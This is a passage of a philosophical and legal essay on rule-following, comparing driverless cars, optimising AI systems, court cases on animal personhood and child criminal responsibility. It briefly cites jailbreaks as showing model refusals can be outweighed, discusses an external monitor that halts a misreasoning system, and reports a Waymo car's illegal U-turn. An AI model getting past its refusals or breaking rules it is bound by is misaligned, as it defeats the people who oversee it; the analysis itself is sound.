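Shapiro proposed a stricter account in *The Difference That Rules Make* (1998). He argued that when someone commits herself to a rule, she makes disobedience something she cannot feasibly choose when the time comes, just as a person who has locked her phone in a drawer cannot answer it on impulse. She does not obey because she has compared obeying with disobeying and found obeying better. This fits the experience of many drivers, who do not usually consider crossing on red. It fits less well with a driver who is tempted to cross and only just resists, because she seems to be following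 the rule too.

A rule can also guide people simply by giving them information about what to do. Hart's "puzzled man" is willing to do what the law requires if someone will tell him what that is. A British tourist who wonders whether she may turn right on red in California is in the same position, and she needs information rather than a threat. Shapiro objects that theories that explain law entirely by sanctions account for the bad man but not for people like her.

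### Pricing a red light

Suppose a company programs a driverless car to do whatever scores highest. Waiting at the light scores 0. Crossing on red scores a gain of 10 minus a penalty. With a penalty of 8, crossing scores 2, so the car crosses. With a penalty of 100, crossing scores −90, so the car stops. Hart's observer would now see a car that obeys traffic lights. But if a passenger who is about to miss her flight offers enough money to raise the gain to 101, crossing scores 1 and the car crosses.

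The chance of getting caught matters too. If the police catch one crossing in twenty, a penalty of 100 amounts to only 5 on average, less than the 10 the car gains by crossing. The car would stop only at junctions where the chance of getting caught was greater than one in ten.

Now suppose another company's software deletes crossing from the list of options whenever the light is red, then picks the remaining option with the highest score.

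| Gain from crossing | Penalty if caught | Chance of getting caught | Average penalty | Car with a penalty | Car with the option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 100% | 8 | Crosses | Stops |
| 10 | 100 | 100% | 100 | Stops | Stops |
| 101 | 100 | 100% | 100 | Crosses | Stops |
| 10 | 100 | 5% | 5 | Crosses | Stops |

If the price of an action equals the harm it does to others, people will do it only when they gain more than others lose. Many cities charge for parking on roughly this principle, but traffic law treats red lights differently. Many countries add penalty points to the fine and take away the licence of a driver who collects too many, so a rich driver cannot simply go on paying. The law may use penalties to influence the bad man, but it requires him to stop even when crossing would be worth the fine to him.

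### An ambulance behind the car

Removing the option looks less attractive if an ambulance with its siren on is stuck behind the car, because the car will not move. The designers of the car with the penalty could assign a value of 1,000 to letting the ambulance through, and that car would then move. But it would still move for the passenger who offered enough to make the gain 101.

Raz's account suggests a better design, in which the rule should exclude haste and profit as reasons to run the light, however large the profit, but need not exclude saving a life. Whether a reason defeats the rule then depends on its kind and not merely its size. This design leaves open who decides whether such a reason is present. A driver who pulls forward to let an ambulance through may hit a cyclist who has a green light and hasn't heard the siren. Perhaps for this reason, under the British Highway Code, drivers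 should make way for emergency vehicles while still complying with traffic signs. British law lets the ambulance itself pass the red light in some circumstances, but gives no general permission to the driver in front.

A ban on going through a red light to make way for an ambulance seems sensible for human drivers, who may panic when they hear a siren. It might be too strict for a car whose sensors cover all directions and reliably detect whether the junction is clear. Lawmakers could reasonably make an exception for such a car if the ambulance is responding to an emergency, the car has no other way to make room, and it can move forward slowly without endangering anyone. It would be unwise to let each manufacturer decide when the time saved for an ambulance is worth the risk, because the risk falls mainly on other people.

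### Whether an optimiser can respond to norms

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that no system that works entirely by optimising can be governed by norms, whatever penalties its designers choose. Her main target is language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank a model's answers, another model learns to predict their rankings as a single score, and training then adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. The argument is meant to apply to any system in which maximising some quantity determines every step and every output. It runs roughly as follows:

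1. A system governed by norms must treat some actions as forbidden, and not just as costly. Sarma calls this incommensurability.
2. It must also be able to halt when it is about to do something forbidden, even if continuing would score higher. She calls this apophatic responsiveness.
3. A system that only maximises a score has to measure everything it values on one scale.
4. On a single scale, enough of one thing can outweigh any amount of another. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction.
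5. Such a system always produces the option with the highest score, so it can switch to a different option but can never simply halt.
6. It therefore cannot be governed by norms, and making it larger or training it for longer will not help.

Sarma adds that the alarm that halts the system cannot depend on the system's own reasoning. If that reasoning has gone wrong, its conclusion that all is well is unreliable, and a separate monitor that also reasoned would need its own monitor. She compares the alarm to a watchdog timer, which restarts a computer when its main program hangs.

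Steps 3 and 4 are true of the car that crosses for a gain of 101, but much less clearly true of language models in use. Training pushes a model towards higher scores, but a finished model does not normally look up the score of each possible answer before producing one. Sarma makes a similar point in explaining why human beings are not mere optimisers. She argues that evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success but left us with mechanisms that work by their own logic instead of calculating reproductive success at every step. Training might likewise leave a model disposed to refuse certain requests without comparing scores.

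Sarma replies that any disposition produced by such training is only a weighted part of the reward. As evidence she cites jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it would normally refuse to do. Jailbreaks show that models' refusals are often unreliable, but not that refusing could never be more than avoiding a penalty that other rewards can outweigh. People can also be talked out of their principles, and we don't conclude that they never had any. Sarma's argument may fit some driverless cars better than it fits language models, because a car's software often compares possible paths by their total penalties while it is driving.

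### Constraints and ranked priorities

An engineer who agreed with Sarma about penalties might try making the penalty for crossing on red infinite. But then any uncertainty causes a problem. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that a dirty traffic light is really red, driving past it has an infinite expected penalty. So does nearly everything else a car could do on a public road, and the car can no longer use the score to choose between actions. Sarma therefore seems right to call infinite penalties unstable.

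A hard constraint, like the one that deletes crossing from the list of options, avoids this difficulty because it assigns no number to the forbidden action. The software therefore has nothing to compare with the passenger's offer, however large it is. Sarma objects that this is external management, because an optimiser is still not governed by the norm if a filter blocks what it would otherwise do. This may be true of the optimiser, but the police stop the whole car, and it is hard to see why it should matter legally which part contains the constraint. Sarma leaves open whether a system that combined an optimiser with other components could qualify, so her argument does not rule out such a car.

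Her stronger objection is that norms apply to situations that nobody has listed. The constraint "never enter the junction on red" gives the right answer about the passenger and her flight but the wrong one about the ambulance. Some trade-offs also return because the car can't be certain what it sees. If it is 98% sure that the light is green, someone has to decide whether that is sure enough. A very strict threshold will keep the car stopped at green lights in bright sunshine, while a looser one will occasionally let it through a red.

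Another approach is to rank the car's goals, so that a lower goal counts only when the options are equal on all the higher ones. The ranking might be:

- avoid hitting anyone;
- make way for emergency vehicles;
- do not cross on red;
- save time.

If there is no ambulance, the car waits at the red light whether the passenger offers 101 or a million, because only crossing would break the third rule. If an ambulance is behind it, the car crosses if it has no other way to let the ambulance through and can cross without hitting anyone.

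Sarma replies that ranked goals conceal a trade-off, because at some point the system must stop pursuing the first goal and turn to the second. This is a good objection to the first goal on the list. A car that minimised the risk of hitting anyone would never drive, so its designers must decide what risk is low enough, and in doing so they trade some safety for usefulness. But the objection is a poor one to the third goal, obeying the rule about red lights, because a car can comply fully by not crossing on red and doesn't have to trade any compliance for its other goals. An optimiser can therefore apply some rules without weighing them against other goals, although its designers must still make trade-offs about risk.

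### A simulated car hears a siren

Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025), in *Normative active inference*, simulated a car in a situation much like the one with the ambulance. Active inference is a theory, drawn from the life sciences, of how agents perceive and act. An agent in such a model predicts what it will observe if it follows each available plan. It then favours plans with a low expected free energy, which one can write as:

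expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk here means how much the predicted observations differ from the ones the agent prefers. Ambiguity means how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew the true state of the world.

The simulated car is in the left lane and can stay there or move to the right. A solid line means it should stay in its lane, and a dashed line means it may cross. A siren indicates an emergency, in which the car should move over even if the line is solid. The car mildly prefers to reach the right lane in normal conditions and strongly prefers it in an emergency. It also dislikes being honked at, which happens only when it crosses a solid line. It starts with an 87.5% probability that conditions are normal.

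Constant and colleagues ran seven versions of this scenario. When the line was solid, the car moved up to the decision point and stayed there if there was no siren, but crossed despite the honking if there was one. It crossed a dashed line with or without a siren. When a solid line later became dashed and there was no siren, it waited for the change. The car became more confident in its choice once it heard the siren. The researchers regard its earlier lack of confidence as a useful kind of vigilance, because a car that was certain there was no emergency would be slow to respond to one.

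This handles the ambulance better than a fixed penalty does. The siren changes how much weight the car gives to moving over, and nothing in the model lets a passenger's money do the same. But within each situation the car still weighs everything on one scale, and a strong enough preference against honking would keep it in its lane with an ambulance behind it. Sarma anticipates this kind of defence and replies that a choice made by minimising free energy is still only instrumental, which seems right about this simulation. Honking is the only thing in the model that counts against crossing a solid line, so the car keeps to its lane for the bad man's reason. If it learned that nobody honks at three in the morning, it would have no reason to avoid crossing the line then.

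The results also depend on numbers the researchers chose for illustration. The researchers describe the model as a module designed for one task, and it does not learn from experience in the simulations. The simulations show that active inference can represent a conflict between two traffic rules and resolve it as a sensible driver would, but not that a car could recognise such a conflict in real traffic, where the solid line might be worn away or the siren might be on another street.

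### No box for "robot"

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, a city south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a driverless taxi made an illegal U-turn in front of them. The taxi belonged to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. ABC7 News' *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* (2025) puts the incident on a Friday night, while the Associated Press report published by Newsday (2025) puts it early on Saturday morning.

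The officers stopped the car and found nobody in the driver's seat. They did not write a ticket because, as the department explained online, their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'". A sergeant told the Associated Press that officers could issue a ticket for a moving violation only to a human driver or operator. They could have left a parking ticket on the same car, so the law can impose some penalties without finding a driver who understood the rule. The rules on moving violations, however, were written for cars with a driver to receive the ticket.

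The officers reported what they called a glitch to Waymo and said they hoped reprogramming would prevent more illegal turns. Waymo said it was looking into the matter. The police department's post attracted more than 500 comments, many from people who were angry that the police had not ticketed the company. As Hart would expect of people who accept a traffic rule, they criticised a breach and demanded that somebody answer for it. They held Waymo responsible rather than the car.

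### A notice to the manufacturer

California had already passed a law for such cases. Assembly Bill 1777, enacted in 2024, lets police officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see an apparent traffic violation. According to the CalMatters digest of the bill, this applies to violations committed while the car's autonomous technology is switched on. The officer records the alleged violation and details such as the date, time and place. But the section on notices could not take effect until the state's Department of Motor Vehicles issued regulations, so the officers in San Bruno could not use it. The department announced the regulations on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, and officers have been able to issue notices since 1 July.

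The manufacturer must pass the notice to the department within 72 hours of issue, unless the department sets a different period, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*. The law firm Covington, in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), gives the deadline under the regulations as 72 hours from receipt. A notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can dispute what happened.

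These notices, which some press reports call citations, are not tickets and carry no fine, according to the motoring site Wheelfront. The department said in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2026) that it would investigate each notice and decide whether the company had to fix anything. If the company cannot fix the problem, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its operating permit.

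This has an advantage over a small fine, which a company with thousands of cars could treat as a cost of doing business, like the penalty of 8. A company that loses its permit cannot pay to keep operating. But the threat will influence the company only if the department is willing to carry it out, and a regulator might hesitate to take a popular taxi service off the road over U-turns. Combining a fine for each violation with the threat to the permit would probably work better than either alone.

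Under this system, the officer applies a behavioural standard, so she only has to see what the car did. Nobody has to establish whether the car understood the sign, or whether its software weighed the ban on U-turns against other goals or ruled out illegal U-turns altogether. The car and the company each need some of the abilities that an individual driver would need. The car has to detect the sign and control its own movements, while the company's employees have to understand the notice, explain what went wrong and change the software. If they do this well, the car's inability to explain itself hardly matters to the officer.

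The bill also gives the manufacturer a duty in emergencies. An emergency official can send it an electronic message marking out an area, and the manufacturer must direct its cars to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. The official decides that there is an emergency, so the cars do not have to work it out from sirens. However, two minutes is too long for an ambulance waiting behind a car at a red light, so the car still needs a way to respond by itself.

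### Careful and competent drivers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 became law on 20 May of that year. Before a vehicle can be authorised as self-driving, it must pass a test of whether it can travel safely and legally without a person watching the road. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles to guide this decision, aiming for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". In June 2025, the government announced that it would allow early pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. At that time it planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

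The standard requires better driving than the human average, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. English law already applied a similar standard to people. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held that a learner driver who injured her instructor had to meet the same standard of care as a competent, experienced driver, even though she was doing her best. Human drivers normally have their capacities checked once, through tests of eyesight, knowledge and skill before they get a licence, and afterwards are judged mostly on their conduct. The Act does much the same for vehicles, though the advance check is also of how they perform.

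Once a vehicle is authorised, a company called the authorised self-driving entity takes responsibility for how it drives. A person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, is generally immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself. She keeps other duties, such as making sure the car is insured, and she may have to take over if the car signals her to. If the vehicle drives in a way that would be a traffic offence for a human driver, regulators can order the company to remedy the problem, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. As in California, the duties fall on a company that the law already treats as a person, and neither system needs to give legal duties to the AI itself.

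The British test also tolerates some mistakes. A vehicle counts as travelling legally if its risk of committing traffic infractions is acceptably low, even if it isn't zero. A human driver who goes through a red light for the first time in twenty years has still committed an offence. The difference makes some sense, because authorisation is a decision about how a type of vehicle will behave over millions of miles, and no regulator could promise that it will never make an illegal turn. But a company should take even one such turn seriously, because every other car running the same software may make the same mistake, whereas a human driver's mistake is usually hers alone.

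## The chimpanzee Tommy and the elephant Happy: must a person be able to bear duties?

When a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, a company is held responsible, so nobody has had to decide whether the car itself could bear a duty. American judges have faced a similar question in cases about captive animals, and several have concluded that a being that cannot bear duties cannot be a legal person or have a person's right to liberty.

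The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American organisation that wants courts to recognise some animals as legal persons, brought these cases. In 2013 it asked a New York court for a writ of habeas corpus on behalf of Tommy, a chimpanzee who lived on private property in Gloversville. Habeas corpus is a procedure in which a court makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner, and orders the prisoner's release if the jailer can't. Someone else can apply on the prisoner's behalf.

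The organisation wanted the court to treat Tommy as a person with a right not to be confined. It submitted statements from experts who described chimpanzees as self-aware and autonomous. It did not claim that Tommy's keepers had broken any law on keeping wild animals, or ask for better conditions. The trial judge refused the request, and the organisation appealed.

### The argument from duties

Peters (2014), in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, rejected the appeal on behalf of all five judges. She admitted that the lack of any precedent for freeing an animal did not settle the matter, since courts had found new uses for habeas corpus over time. Her main reason was that chimpanzees cannot bear duties. One can set out her argument like this:

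1. A legal person has both rights and duties, because society grants rights in exchange for accepting responsibilities.
2. A being that cannot fulfil duties or answer for breaking them cannot take part in this exchange.
3. Chimpanzees cannot fulfil legal duties or answer for breaking them.
4. So a chimpanzee is not a legal person, and does not have the right to liberty that habeas corpus protects.

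Companies can still be persons on this argument because they pay taxes and damages. Peters took the idea of an exchange from social contract theory, which justifies government by an agreement, real or imagined, among the people who live under it. She also relied on *Black's Law Dictionary*, which quoted the jurist John Salmond's definition of a person as any being that the law regards as capable of "rights and duties". The Nonhuman Rights Project later pointed out that the dictionary had misquoted Salmond, who wrote "rights or duties". On his definition, a being with rights and no duties would be a person.

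In a later case about Hercules and Leo, two chimpanzees at a state university, a New York trial court held that the organisation was entitled to sue but that the court had to follow *Lavery*, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center. In *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood*, Tommy's lawyer, Wise, called *Lavery* unprecedented because it made the ability to bear duties a condition of having any legal right.

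Rights and duties do go together in one sense, because one person's right can imply a duty for someone else. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld pointed out in 1913 that if a landowner has a right that her neighbour stay off her land, the neighbour has a duty to stay off it. Likewise, if Tommy had a right not to be confined, somebody else would have a duty not to confine him, but this would not imply that Tommy had duties himself. The claim that he must have duties too needs the support of the social contract.

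### Infants and people in a coma

The obvious objection to requiring that a person be able to bear duties is that a court would hear a habeas corpus petition for a newborn or a man in a permanent coma, though neither can fulfil legal duties. Some lawyers would say that a newborn can owe duties, but she cannot answer for breaking them.

Peters accepted in a footnote that some humans are less able than others to bear duties, but thought this made no difference because human beings "collectively" have that ability. In 2017 another New York appeals court, ruling on new petitions for Tommy and a chimpanzee called Kiko, answered similarly that infants and people in a coma are still human beings and members of the human community.

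This reply replaces the claim that each person must be able to bear duties with the claim that each person must belong to a kind whose members normally can. The new claim protects newborns, but its defenders must explain why an individual should get a right because of what others of its kind can do. They must also explain why the relevant kind is the species, since Tommy was a great ape and some great apes, namely human beings, bear duties.

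Social contract theory doesn't seem to provide either reason. DiFiore (2022) wrote the majority opinion in a later case, *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*. Her colleague Rowan Wilson argued in dissent that nothing in the theory lets some members of a species bind the others without their consent. He thought people give rights to infants and profoundly disabled adults simply because they want to, whatever their motives.

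A defender of the species reply might point out that most infants grow up to bear duties and that most people in comas once bore them. But some people are born with disabilities so severe that they will never understand a rule, and no court would allow someone to lock them up without justification.

Richard Cupp, a law professor whose work Peters cited, has a better argument for limiting these rights to humans. He fears that if judges start to award rights for intelligence, society will gradually care less about humans who have little of it. But the Nonhuman Rights Project argued only that autonomy is enough for a right to liberty, not that humans need autonomy to have that right. A court could hold that being either human or autonomous is enough, and no human would lose any legal rights. Cupp might reply that attitudes would change even if the law did not. That is possible, but nobody has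 shown that countries that protect animals more strictly treat disabled people worse.

### The philosophers' brief

In 2018 a group of philosophers, including Kristin Andrews, Gary Comstock and G. K. D. Crozier, submitted a brief to New York's highest court in support of Tommy and Kiko. They later expanded it into a book, *Chimpanzee Rights* (2018). They identified four ideas of personhood in the earlier rulings and argued that none gave a good reason to exclude chimpanzees.

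They called membership of the human species an arbitrary criterion, since species change gradually and biologists do not define them by a shared essence. Choosing our species rather than a wider group, such as the primates, therefore requires an argument from outside biology. They also replied that Peters had the order of the social contract wrong. In the classic theories of Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau, the people who make the contract are already persons, so the contract may make them citizens but can't make anything a person. Those theories also don't imply that someone who cannot take on duties has no rights.

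The philosophers also considered community membership as a criterion. On this view, Tommy and Kiko might already belong to human society, because humans had brought them into it and made them dependent on humans. The remaining criterion was having certain capacities, such as autonomy, and the philosophers argued that chimpanzees have enough of these.

Their reply about the social contract seems correct and is the strongest objection to *Lavery*. Their reply about species is less decisive. The law often draws lines that don't come from biology, such as an eighteenth birthday, because a clear line is easier to apply than an assessment of each individual. But people usually defend an age limit on the grounds that it roughly tracks something else, such as maturity. If being human is supposed to track the ability to bear duties, we still have to explain why the law protects humans who will never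 have that ability.

The court declined to hear the case in 2018. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with that outcome but criticised the reasoning in the earlier rulings. He wrote that even if animals cannot bear duties, the same is true of infants and comatose adults, yet nobody thinks it improper to seek habeas corpus for one's child or for a parent with dementia.

### Happy in the Bronx Zoo

Four years later the same court did hear a case about an animal, an Asian elephant named Happy. She had been taken into captivity at about the age of one and had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years. The zoo kept her apart from its only other elephant, Patty, because they were hostile to each other. The Nonhuman Rights Project wanted to move Happy to a sanctuary. The zoo's witnesses replied that she was healthy, knew her keepers, and had become distressed during short moves within the zoo.

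The court ruled against Happy by five votes to two. Chief Judge DiFiore repeated the argument from duties, adding that animals can't be held accountable either individually or, in Peters's word, "collectively". Her main argument, though, was that habeas corpus protects human beings because they are human, so an elephant's intelligence is irrelevant. She also noted that the organisation was asking for Happy to be moved from one confinement to another, whereas in New York the writ normally leads to immediate release.

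This version avoids the objection about infants, because no human being has to show any ability. But it also makes the argument from duties unnecessary, and it doesn't explain why being human should be the test. Judge Jenny Rivera, who also dissented, called the reasoning circular. A defender could say that judges are entitled to follow the line the law has always drawn and leave any change to the legislature. That is a reasonable view of a judge's job and a reason for caution about changing the law, but it doesn't show that a being without duties can't have rights.

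DiFiore also worried that a ruling for Happy might disrupt farming, medical research and pet ownership, and that judges would have no clear standard for deciding which species could sue. If elephants qualify, she asked, what about dolphins, dogs, cows, pigs or chickens, many of which people keep in far worse conditions than Happy's? This argument is better than the one about duties because it avoids any doubtful claim about infants, but it relies on a prediction that judges could not or would not stop at a few species.

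### The dissents

Judge Wilson thought it did not matter whether Happy was a "person". In his view, the majority had confused who can confer rights with who can hold them. Legislators can give rights to an elephant even though it cannot give rights to anyone. He pointed to the federal law that forbids people to capture or kill bald eagles without a permit. He concluded that because this law gives people a duty, it gives eagles a right, although eagles have no duties.

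Hohfeld held that a right implies a duty in somebody else, but perhaps not every duty gives a right to the thing it concerns. A law against damaging an old church, for example, doesn't give the church a right. Wilson could answer that an eagle, unlike a church, has interests that the law can serve. This makes his view plausible if lawmakers acted at least partly for the eagles' sake, rather than only to preserve a national symbol.

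Wilson also described how judges had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people, and wives and children under the control of husbands and fathers, when the law otherwise gave them few or no rights. The best-known case is from 1772, when Lord Mansfield freed James Somerset, an enslaved man held on a ship bound for Jamaica. DiFiore called the comparison with Happy "odious". The dissenters said they were showing only that a court could issue the writ before the law had recognised somebody's liberty, and were not equating people with elephants.

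The history supports that point. But enslaved adults and married women could understand rules and answer for their conduct, so freeing them doesn't show that habeas corpus can protect a being without those abilities. The cases about young children are more useful, because small children cannot bear legal duties and the courts still examined where they should live.

Neither dissenter thought Happy should win automatically. Wilson wanted a trial judge to hear evidence and weigh the value of her confinement to her, the zoo and society against the value of releasing her. He thought a ruling in her favour would not entitle other animals, even other elephants, to a transfer. Rivera relied more on Happy's autonomy and would have ordered her transfer to a sanctuary, but she too said she did not put animals on an equal footing with humans.

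### Colorado, Michigan and Hawaii

American courts have so far sided with the majority in *Breheny*, though not always for the same reason. The Colorado Supreme Court's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025) concerned five elderly African elephants, Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo. The trial judge had to assume at that stage that the Nonhuman Rights Project's factual claims were true, and he accepted that the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary. But he found that their confinement broke no law.

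All six judges who took part in the appeal agreed that the elephants could not sue. They relied on a Colorado statute that makes habeas corpus available to "any person". They mentioned a Connecticut ruling that elephants cannot bear duties, but did not adopt that reasoning. They also rejected the idea that a being must pass a test of autonomy. In their view, the protection comes from being a person, and the legislature would have said so plainly if it had meant to include animals.

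The statute's wording is less clear than the judges suggested. Colorado law defines "person" to include companies, trusts and any "other legal entity", so the word does not always mean a human being, and whether an elephant is a legal entity is what the case disputes. Still, it is hard to believe that the legislators who wrote "any person" had elephants in mind, and the judges' inference about their intent seems sound.

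Later that year, Michigan's Court of Appeals used the argument from duties when it refused to order the release of seven chimpanzees from a private zoo (Simpson, 2025, *Nonhuman Rights Project Loses Another "Personhood" Case*). The judges described the capacity to give up some natural liberty and submit to the community's laws as a central aspect of personhood, and said that chimpanzees cannot make this exchange. They also rejected the comparison with slavery, reasoning that slavery failed to honor the personhood of human beings, so ending it did not extend personhood beyond the species. This is a fair reply to the comparison, but infants cannot make the exchange either, so the judges' view has the same problem as Peters's.

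The Los Angeles Times' *Why captive elephants deserve their day in court* (2026) recounts that a California court ruled that habeas corpus was only for humans, after the Los Angeles Zoo had moved its last two elephants to Tulsa. The organisation had a small success in Pennsylvania in January 2026, when a judge issued a habeas corpus order for five elephants at the Pittsburgh Zoo and set a hearing on the zoo's request to dismiss the case, according to WPXI's *Court orders advance animal rights group's lawsuit against Pittsburgh Zoo*. Such an order begins an inquiry into the confinement but doesn't decide that an elephant is a person.

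Hawaii's Supreme Court heard a case in November 2026 about Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo, after a lower appeals court had ruled against them in January. Fahey, by then retired from the New York court, had supported the elephants in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026). Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants* reports that Justice Sabrina McKenna worried at the hearing about a "slippery slope" and said the court would have to set reasonable limits if it recognised such a claim. Her concern, which DiFiore had also raised about other species, was not about whether elephants can bear duties.

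Some courts abroad have been more willing to grant habeas corpus to animals. In 2016 an Argentine judge granted it to a chimpanzee called Cecilia and ordered her moved from a zoo to a sanctuary in Brazil. A Colombian court granted it to a bear in 2017, but the Constitutional Court later ruled that the writ did not apply to animals. Legislatures can also settle the question, as Utah's did by barring personhood for both animals and AI.

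### What a right not to be confined requires

Peters treated legal personhood as a single package of rights and duties. Visa Kurki's bundle theory distinguishes passive from active personhood, so one can ask whether Tommy could have the first without the second. Protection from confinement is a passive position because one can hold it without doing anything. Tommy's keepers would have to understand the rule protecting him, notice that it applied to him and control their own conduct. Tommy would not have to know that the rule existed, just as a newborn does not have to know about the law that protects her.

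Some legal philosophers would object that a right is more than protection. On the will theory of rights, the holder must have some control over the other person's duty, as a landowner does when she lets her neighbour cross her land. On the interest theory, the duty need only exist partly for the holder's sake. A group of British legal academics argued in Happy's case that she could have a right on either theory, because a representative could exercise the control for her, as parents and guardians already do for children.

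Finding the right representative is harder for an elephant. The Colorado trial judge held that the Nonhuman Rights Project had not shown that it was better placed than the zoo to speak for the elephants. The choice is difficult because both sides said they wanted what was best for the animals and neither could ask them. But this difficulty concerns evidence and who should speak, not whether the elephants could follow rules.

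The ability to follow rules affects what happens after a release. An adult who leaves prison can live among other people partly because she can stop at a red light and keep out of other people's houses. Happy could not have been released onto the streets around the zoo, and nobody suggested that she should be. DiFiore took the request for a transfer as an admission that Happy had no right to liberty. But a court cannot release a toddler onto the street either, and Wilson showed that English judges used habeas corpus to move children from one custodian to another. Being unable to follow rules limits where someone can safely live, but it doesn't follow that others may confine her wherever they choose.

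If Happy had won, she would have held very few of the positions that make up legal personhood, and someone might still have owned her, so Kurki's theory would hardly require us to call her a person. That may help judges who want to protect an animal's liberty without changing the law on farms and pets, but it doesn't help where the statute uses the word "person", as Colorado's does.

### Whether chimpanzees have rules

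Peters thought it too obvious to need evidence that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. She was surely right about the laws of New York. But Wilson argued that Happy was responsible enough not to hurt her keepers, because she could have trampled them and did not. Her restraint alone shows only that she conformed to a rule against hurting people. She may have liked her keepers, or feared punishment, since trainers have long used a hooked rod to control elephants.

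Researchers have looked for something closer to rule-following in apes. For *Conformity to cultural norms of tool use in chimpanzees* (2005), Andrew Whiten, Victoria Horner and Frans de Waal taught a high-ranking female from each of two captive groups, out of sight of the others, to get food out of a device with a stick. One learned to lift part of the device and the other to poke it. After they returned to their groups, all but two of 32 chimpanzees learned to get the food, and most used the method of their own group's expert. In a third group, which had no expert, none succeeded. Some chimpanzees discovered the other method but later went back to the one most of their companions used.

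This is good evidence that chimpanzees conform to those around them. It is weaker evidence that they follow a rule, because the researchers didn't find that other chimpanzees objected when one used a different method. People in an office may all drink from the same brand of mug without thinking it wrong to use another.

Jessica Flack, Lisa Jeannotte and de Waal studied enforcement in *Play Signaling and the Perception of Social Rules by Juvenile Chimpanzees* (2004). A mother may break up a game if an older chimpanzee is too rough with her child. When the mother was close by, the older playmates signaled more often that they were only playing, but they also played more roughly. The researchers concluded that the signals probably served to stop her from ending the game. The older chimpanzees resemble Holmes's bad man in this respect, since he heeds a rule only to avoid the penalty.

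In *Chimpanzees' Bystander Reactions to Infanticide* (2015), Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues studied how chimpanzees react to a breach that does not affect them. They showed captive chimpanzees films of unfamiliar chimpanzees attacking an infant and, for comparison, films of chimpanzees cracking nuts, chimpanzees hunting a monkey, and adult males displaying or fighting. The captive chimpanzees looked far longer at the attacks on the infant, but did not generally become more agitated. The researchers suggested that chimpanzees may recognise a violation among strangers but react emotionally only when it happens in their own group.

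Longer looking could also mean surprise. H. L. A. Hart's observer at the junction would stare if a car drove through a red light, even if all he knew was that cars usually stop. The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations, such as a general interest in aggression, but they can't tell from looking time alone whether the reaction is "this doesn't happen" or "this shouldn't happen".

A test of punishment addresses that distinction more directly. In *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees* (2012), Katrin Riedl and colleagues gave chimpanzees a chance to punish another chimpanzee that had stolen food. Dominant chimpanzees retaliated when their own food was stolen, but did not punish thefts from others, even from relatives. This is evidence that they didn't accept a general rule against theft, since people who accept a rule usually mind when others break it. It doesn't prove that they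 have no rules, because they could disapprove without punishing, and they may care about harm to infants but not about stolen food.

Andrews, one of the philosophers behind the brief, thinks that many animals do have norms. In *Naïve Normativity* (2020), she argued that thinking about what one ought to do rests on four simpler abilities: identifying agents, distinguishing one's own group from others, learning its traditions, and responding to what is appropriate in that group. In later work with Evan Westra, she described norms as patterns of conformity that a community maintains socially. On this account, animals can have norms without thinking that others ought to conform, as long as they respond to one another in ways that keep the pattern going.

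Marco Schmidt and Hannes Rakoczy set a higher standard in *On the Uniqueness of Human Normative Attitudes* (2019). They hold that a creature has norms only if it sees actions as right or wrong by a standard that applies to everyone, as young children seem to when they protest at a puppet that plays a game incorrectly. On this view, apes may have habits, expect others to behave in certain ways, and fear retaliation without having norms.

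The two sides partly mean different things by "norm". Andrews later defines a norm as a behavioural standard that a whole group can meet, while Schmidt and Rakoczy are looking for something like Hart's acceptance. They would also expect different results from experiments, so the dispute isn't only about words. If a chimpanzee with nothing to gain corrected a companion who used the wrong method, and the companion then changed its behaviour even when alone, it would be much harder to explain this as habit alone. Experiments so far show conformity and attention to enforcement more clearly than they show acceptance.

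Even if Andrews is right that chimpanzees have norms of their own, they would still lack the ability to bear duties under human law. A keeper might train Tommy to stay behind a painted line and to move back if he strayed over it, but she could not give him notice that crossing it was an offence, or ask him afterwards why he had done it.

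## A child defendant and an autistic adult: how courts test the ability to follow rules

The law assumes that most human beings, unlike Tommy the chimpanzee, can understand its rules and act on them, but courts sometimes have to decide whether a particular person can. An Australian court had to decide whether an eleven-year-old boy had known enough to deserve punishment, and an English court had to decide whether an autistic man could make a decision for himself when he did not understand a rule that protects other people.

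### What the boy knew

The High Court of Australia's *RP v The Queen* (2016) concerned a boy, identified as RP, who had sexually abused his six-year-old brother twice within a few weeks. RP was about eleven and a half at the time. The dispute at trial was over whether he had known that his acts were seriously wrong, as nobody contested that he had committed them.

The common law presumes that a child under fourteen cannot be criminally responsible. Lawyers call such a child *doli incapax*, Latin for "incapable of wrong". The rule seems to have existed by the first half of the seventeenth century, and it softened a harsh criminal law. In New South Wales, where RP lived, a child under ten can never be guilty of a crime. From ten to thirteen the presumption applies, but the prosecution can rebut it by proving beyond reasonable doubt that the child knew the act was seriously wrong in a moral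 sense.

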